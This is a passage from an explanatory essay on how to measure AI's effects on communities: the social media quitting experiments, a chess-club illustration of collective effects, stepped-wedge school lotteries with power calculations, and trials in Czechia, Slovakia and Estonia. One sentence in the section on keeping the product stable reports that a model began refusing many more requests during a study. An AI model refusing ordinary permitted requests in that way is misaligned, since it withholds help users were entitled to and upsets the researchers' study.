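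Without payment or blocking, though, participants may not change their use enough for an experiment to measure an effect. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on four experiments with more than 870 young adults, in which researchers asked some of the participants to limit their social media use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. The limits did not improve mental health, but the vast majority of people with a limit went over it, so the result is better evidence of how hard it is to cut back than of what social media does.

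### Persuasion and displaced news

The persuasion experiment is reassuring about one danger, a chatbot that secretly argues for a policy. But television probably lowered American turnout by displacing local news, which required no persuasion. Turnout fell in Canada too, without a significant change in the parties' vote shares.

An experiment in 1950 could have given two groups of families a television and secretly slanted the programmes of one group. The results might well have shown that the slant barely changed anyone's opinions. But the experiment would have missed any fall in voter turnout caused by watching television instead of reading the paper, because both groups had made that switch.

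Velez and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation. The researchers paid all three groups to use the chatbot every week. If those conversations replaced time spent reading the local newspaper, they did so in every group, so comparing the groups would not show the effect. A study of whether chatbots displace news would need a group with no chatbot, and would have to record what people read and whether they voted. Zhao and colleagues' design could do this if a researcher ran it in the weeks before a local election.

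Such an experiment would still measure only the effects on individual readers. A newspaper doesn't print less when one subscriber cancels, but it may close if it loses a fifth of them, and then people who never used a chatbot lose their local news too.

### When a whole community adopts

Suppose a chess club has 30 members and can pay for its hall only if at least 25 of them keep coming. Each member who uses AI in the evenings has a 20 percent chance of leaving. If everyone uses it, about six members leave, 24 remain and the club closes. The table shows how likely one member is to be at the club, depending on whether she uses AI and whether the others do.

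| | Other members don't use AI | Other members use AI |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't use AI | 100% | 0% (club closed) |
| She uses AI | 80% | 0% (club closed) |

An experimenter who gives AI to this one member measures a fall of 20 points, but the fall when all the members adopt AI is 100 points. An experimenter who pays her to stop using AI after the club has closed finds no effect, because she has no club to go back to.

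A club might take a year to close, so an experiment of two or eight weeks would probably miss the closure even if every member of the club took part. Olken's comparison of whole villages in Indonesia includes such losses, because the villages had received different numbers of television channels for years.

Experiments that randomise individuals can also make an effect look larger than it is for the community. If AI helps one student win a scholarship, another student misses out. An experiment would record a gain for the student with AI, but giving everyone AI would not increase the number of scholarships.

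### The dispute over social media experiments

Researchers already disagree about how much experiments on individuals can reveal about the effects of social media. The mental health of American teenagers has worsened since about 2012, and some researchers blame social media. Others reply that the mental health of people paid to quit in experiments improves only slightly, so most of the decline must have another cause.

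*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Gentzkow also did the American television studies. The researchers paid about 35,000 users to leave one of the two platforms before the 2020 presidential election, some for six weeks and the rest for one. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook for six weeks. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. For comparison, they note that young people's scores on another index of emotional state fell by 0.37 standard deviations from 2008 to 2022.

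The best argument for experiments like this is that non-experimental methods are unreliable. Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data in the usual non-experimental ways, and the results were biased in unpredictable directions, much like the link between television and test scores in the 1965 survey. They make no claim about what would happen if everyone quit, and say the effect could differ if many users left at once.

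Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that small effects of quitting are little evidence against the theory that social media harmed teenagers. The theory is about joining as a child and using the platforms for years alongside friends who do the same, whereas the experiments study adults who stop for a few weeks while their friends carry on. Felton calls the effect of changing one person's use a local-intervention effect, and the effect of changing everyone's a global-intervention effect. In the chess club these are 20 and 100 points. A teenager who quits alone still sees posts on friends' phones, and may miss plans those friends make online.

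Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, make a similar case and cite some evidence that the difference is real. In one experiment, Facebook showed some American users a message that let them share that they had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes from the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends, so a study of only the people who saw it would have missed more than four fifths of its effect. The message was designed to spread from friend to friend, though, so the ratio may be different for loneliness or learning.

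Bak-Coleman and colleagues' other main example is an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. People who had been seeing posts in chronological order changed politically when they switched to the platform's algorithm, which chooses posts for them. People who already used the algorithm did not change back when they switched it off. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to asking people who have studied a language for years to give up their language app for a week. They would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. The X result is the most direct evidence that stopping doesn't undo the effects of starting. But the two groups had chosen different settings beforehand, so they may also have been different kinds of people.

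The critics are right that a small individual effect can't rule out a large collective one. But their argument doesn't show that the collective effect is large, and it would leave room for one whatever the experiments found. Evidence from whole communities would help settle the question. When Facebook spread through American colleges, mental health fell by 0.085 standard deviations, not much more than the 0.060 that people gained by leaving Facebook individually in 2020. If collective harm were many times larger than individual harm, one might expect a bigger difference. This is only weak evidence, however, because the two studies used different measures and early Facebook had no news feed.

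The two sides disagree less about what individual experiments are good for. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that a trial of quitting can help a person decide whether to take a break, because that person, like the trial's participants, will be surrounded by people who haven't quit. Zhao and colleagues' result is useful to ChatGPT users in the same way. To measure the effect on a community, Felton recommends randomly assigning whole schools or networks of friends, as do Bak-Coleman and colleagues. This could be done when AI is introduced in phases.

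Some researchers are instead studying changes made by communities or governments. Veramendi (2026), in *Smartphones and children's mental health*, examines a community-led policy of delaying children's first smartphones. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children’s mental health* (2026) announces a study that will use two decades of data to look for effects of those restrictions on young people's health. Policies like these change what a child's friends do as well as what the child does. But if a restriction covers every teenager in a country on the same date, researchers again have no unaffected teenagers of the same age there for comparison.

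## Phasing in AI on purpose

A ministry that buys an AI tool for its schools can rarely train every teacher in the same month, so some schools have to wait. If it chooses them by lottery, it creates a staggered rollout, which AI companies mostly didn't provide. The early schools then differ from the waiting ones only by chance, so researchers don't have to assume parallel trends, which they had to do with television. Because a whole school starts together, the comparison also includes the effects of classmates and teachers using the tool, which experiments on individuals leave out.

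### Drawing lots for the order

Suppose 40 schools want the tool and the ministry can train ten a term. It draws the schools' names in four groups of ten.

| Schools | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 | Term 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Group B | Waiting | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Group C | Waiting | Waiting | Tool | Tool |
| Group D | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Tool |

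Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design, after the staircase shape of the table. All pupils take the same test at the end of each term. After term 1, researchers can compare the ten schools that have the tool with the thirty that don't, and after term 2 they can compare twenty with twenty. By term 4 every school has the tool, so there is no comparison group left. As in Italy, researchers should avoid a two-way fixed effects regression and compare schools that have the tool only with schools still waiting for it.

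The lottery also makes the permutation test more trustworthy than it was in Italy, because here any school really could have had any date.

Slow effects are harder to measure. Only group D waits for three terms, so the estimate for three terms of use compares just ten schools with ten others. A ministry that cares most about slow effects should form two groups of twenty schools and have the second wait a year or more. The lottery also can't measure an effect that all the schools share. If universities respond to AI by changing their entrance exams, pupils in the waiting schools face the new exams too.

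### How many schools it takes

Pupils in the same school share teachers and often come from similar families, so their scores resemble one another. The intra-school correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. If ρ is 0.15 and each of the 40 schools tests 100 pupils, researchers have to divide the 4,000 pupils by

$$1 + (100 - 1) \times 0.15 = 15.85$$

so the sample carries only as much information as about 252 independent pupils. With half the schools using the tool, the standard error of the difference between the two halves is √(4/252) ≈ 0.126 standard deviations. By convention, an effect is reliably detectable if the trial would find it statistically significant four times out of five, which requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors:

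$$2.8 \times 0.126 \approx 0.35$$

If the pupils were independent, the figure would be 0.09.

An effect of 0.35 is large. The experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed raised unaided scores by 0.19 on average, so a trial of this size would probably miss a typical gain. Some of those experiments found larger gains. Third-year medical students at Jinan University who revised orthopaedics with ChatGPT for a week scored 0.40 higher than those who used ordinary internet resources, and dental students at Wuhan University who had ChatGPT and training videos for a week scored 0.67 higher than those who had only the videos. But gains from a week on one topic may not carry over to a year of ordinary lessons.

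Earlier test scores help a lot, because a school that did well last year will probably do well this year with or without the tool. Controlling for them removes the predictable part of the differences. The smallest detectable effect becomes

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{4}{J}\left[\rho(1-R_b) + \frac{(1-\rho)(1-R_w)}{n}\right]}$$

where J is the number of schools, n is the number of pupils in each, and R_b and R_w are the shares of the variation between and within schools that earlier scores explain. The last column of the table assumes that these shares are 70 and 50 percent.

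| Schools | Pupils per school | Smallest detectable effect, no earlier scores | With earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 200 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 80 | 50 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 154 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Testing twice as many pupils in the same schools barely helps, but spreading the same 4,000 pupils over twice as many schools cuts the smallest detectable effect by a quarter. Detecting a fall of 0.08, the Italian estimate for literacy, would take about 240 schools if pupils' earlier scores are available and about 780 if they are not.

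Effects on voting would be even harder to detect. Suppose a government picks 100 of 200 towns by lot and gives their residents free AI subscriptions two years before the rest. If the change in turnout between elections has a standard deviation of four percentage points across towns, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × 4 × √(4/200) ≈ 1.6 points. Gentzkow estimates that two years of television lowered American turnout by about 0.3 points, so AI's effect would have to be nearly six times as large for the trial to detect it reliably.

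### Random offers and held-back groups

A government that can't keep people away from AI can instead randomise who gets an offer, such as a free subscription or a training course. The offer then serves as an instrument for AI use. Training is the riskier instrument, since a good course might improve a teacher's lessons even if she never opens the tool.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a small trial of this kind. More than 300 college students prepared for exams either with ChatGPT's study mode, which guides them through a problem, or with ordinary online resources and no AI. Students given study mode scored about 15 percent higher in microeconomics, but the difference in neuroscience could have been due to chance. These results measure the effect of having access to study mode (intention-to-treat), and some students used it much less than others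 in the 40-minute sessions.

A company can also release a feature to most users and keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for some months. This adds little work, because companies often release products in phases anyway. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run experiments on how AI changes human performance for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*. One of them called such phased releases an underused opportunity for academics. Change.org tested its writing tool on some of its users for months before the main release. If it had chosen them at random and shared the list, researchers would have had a comparison group inside each country. To measure effects on a community, though, the company would have to withhold the feature from whole cities or universities.

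### A school lottery in Czechia and Slovakia

The trial closest to the 40-school example is of an AI tool meant to make 13- and 14-year-olds more curious. In *Harnessing AI to Spark Curiosity*, Bartos, Cahlikova and colleagues registered a plan for 124 Czech and Slovak schools with about 3,600 pupils. Half the schools, chosen by lottery, were to start in February or March 2026 and use the tool in class for 15 to 60 minutes a week. The others were to wait until September, after the final tests in June. The lottery came after each school had signed up, obtained parents' consent and finished the first round of tests, so no school could refuse those tests because it disliked its start date.

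Bartos and colleagues calculated that they could detect an effect on curiosity as small as 0.14 standard deviations if the intra-school correlation is 0.05, or 0.18 if it is 0.10. The formula above gives the same figures with about 29 pupils per school.

The trial's main weakness is that the early schools also got teacher training, a teaching manual and close monitoring. If their pupils become more curious, the manual may be the reason. A third group of schools with the training and the manual but no AI would separate the AI's effect from theirs, though each group would then be smaller. The company that developed the tool is also running the experiment, through a research subsidiary. The comparison between schools with and without the tool lasts only until June. Bartos and colleagues hope to follow the pupils for longer, expecting that the early schools will have used the tool more, but by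 then the waiting schools will have it too.

### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's programme is much larger but harder to evaluate. AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian) gives upper secondary pupils a version of ChatGPT that asks them questions instead of giving them answers. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, it covered the whole country from the start, about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11, so that every pupil had the same access. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* reports that joining is voluntary, but 154 of 156 schools joined, which leaves two for comparison.

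The start was staggered, but not in ways that help measure AI's effects. Teachers got AI accounts in August 2025. Pupils were to follow in September, but schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons until December, so the app reached pupils in late January 2026. The delay affected every school equally. Ten schools tried the app from mid-October to mid-December, which is too few schools and too short a lead to reveal much about learning. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) lists vocational schools and new tenth graders as the next groups in the plan. Vocational pupils differ from other pupils in many ways, so comparing the two would have the same problems as the television studies, without a chance event like the licence freeze to reduce them.

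The programme does include a randomised trial, run by the University of Tartu with Stanford University and OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes it as a 12-month trial of roughly 20,000 pupils, while a presentation by the programme's chief executive, TI-Hüpe (2026), puts the study at more than 9,000. Neither explains what is assigned at random. Every participating school can have the app, so the trial may compare different versions of it or different guidance. It could then show which version teaches better, but not whether pupils would have learned more without the app. TI-Hüpe plans to publish interim results in the 2026/27 school year and the main results a year later.

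Low use is a further difficulty. By May 2026 the programme had invited 19,674 pupils, of whom 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705 were using the app in a given month. That is 29 percent of those invited. If the app raised those pupils' scores by 0.19 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average pupil would gain

$$0.29 \times 0.19 \approx 0.055$$

Even if the ministry had drawn lots among all 154 schools and had earlier scores for every pupil, it could not have detected an effect smaller than about 0.10.

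### What has to be ready first

Researchers can only collect a baseline before the tool arrives. TI-Hüpe's first survey of 1,117 teachers took place in November and December 2025, about three months after teachers got their accounts. By then 66 percent had changed their homework because of AI, and the survey can't show how many of them had done so before the programme. The figure rose to 71 percent by spring. In *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) found that only nine of 86 papers on AI's harms to public information claimed to measure any impact. They argue that to study trust, researchers would need to record beforehand how much people trust institutions and which sources that trust rests on.

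Researchers also need usage data, which companies hold. Bartos and colleagues arranged to receive logins, time spent and the number of messages, but not the text of the chats. That seems a sensible compromise, since these data are enough to estimate the effect of using the tool. Estonia's law also makes the text harder to use because it treats a pupil's chats as private correspondence, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. Hospitals and courts may be easier places to start because, as Lai and colleagues point out, they already keep records of outcomes and could log each use of AI. A health service that introduced an AI note-taker in its hospitals in random order could compare patients' records without surveying anyone.

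A registered analysis plan commits researchers to their main outcomes before they see any results. Bartos and colleagues registered three main hypotheses, all about curiosity, and specified a correction for testing more than one. Several of the television findings changed between drafts, and a registered plan would have made it easier to tell which of them the researchers had set out to test.

Finally, the product should stay the same. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing many more requests than when the team was designing its study. An update that reaches all users at once does not spoil the comparison within a term, but in the 40-school example, group B would start with a different version of the product from the one group A started with. AI Leap's developers test their app against 19 kinds of tutor-like behaviour and adjust it whenever it falls short. These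 adjustments help pupils but make the app's effects harder to measure. A ministry could ask the company to freeze the app during each term and update it in the holidays.

### Fairness, delay and outside access

A lottery for access to AI can look unfair to students even when researchers try to make it fair. *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (Benedek and Sziklai, 2025) describes a trial in an operations research course in Budapest in spring 2025. Half the students, chosen at random, could use AI in classes and exams, and the other half could not. The researchers raised the marks of whichever group did worse until the averages matched, and both the university's ethics board and its student council approved the trial. Students still objected that the AI group needed far less time to study. About a dozen went to the media, and one wrote to the state secretary for higher education, who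 judged that the experiment might harm equal chances. Shortly before the exams, the university let everyone use AI. The students who had been working without AI then had much less reason to study, so the trial could no longer test its main prediction, that they would learn more.

That experiment took away a tool the previous year's students had been free to use, and it made classmates compete with each other for stipends. A phase-in gives pupils a new tool, and those who wait are in different schools from those who start. The two groups may still compete for the same university places, so the tests should not count towards admission, though some pupils will then try less hard. Benedek and Sziklai also recommend telling students about the experiment before they enrol and letting them opt out. Where a ministry can't supply every school at once, a lottery is arguably fairer than serving the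 keenest or richest schools first.

Delay does harm only if the tool helps and the ministry could have supplied it sooner. Ivo Visak, the head of AI Leap, told Plantera, in *AI in education starts with a question, not an answer*, that AI in schools should be an intervention rather than an experiment, because pupils are already using it without guidance. But the ministry could have made it both an intervention and an experiment. If half of Estonia's schools had waited until September 2026, their pupils would have missed one spring of an app that most of those invited weren't using. The faster AI changes, the stronger the case for short waits, but slow effects are hardest to detect with short waits.

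The hardest objection to answer is that pupils in waiting schools would still have had access to AI. About 90 percent of Estonian high-school pupils were already using chatbots every month, according to 2024 data. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest blocking sites, lending out restricted laptops and offering an amnesty to participants who admit using AI. These measures may work for an afternoon in a laboratory, but hardly for a year of homework. A school lottery can still measure whether pupils do better when their school supplies a particular tool, which is what a ministry needs to know before paying for one. In Estonia, it would have compared pupils who had both a questioning tutor and ordinary ChatGPT with pupils who had only ordinary ChatGPT. Like the Canadian comparison of public and private stations, it would have missed any effect that the two groups shared.
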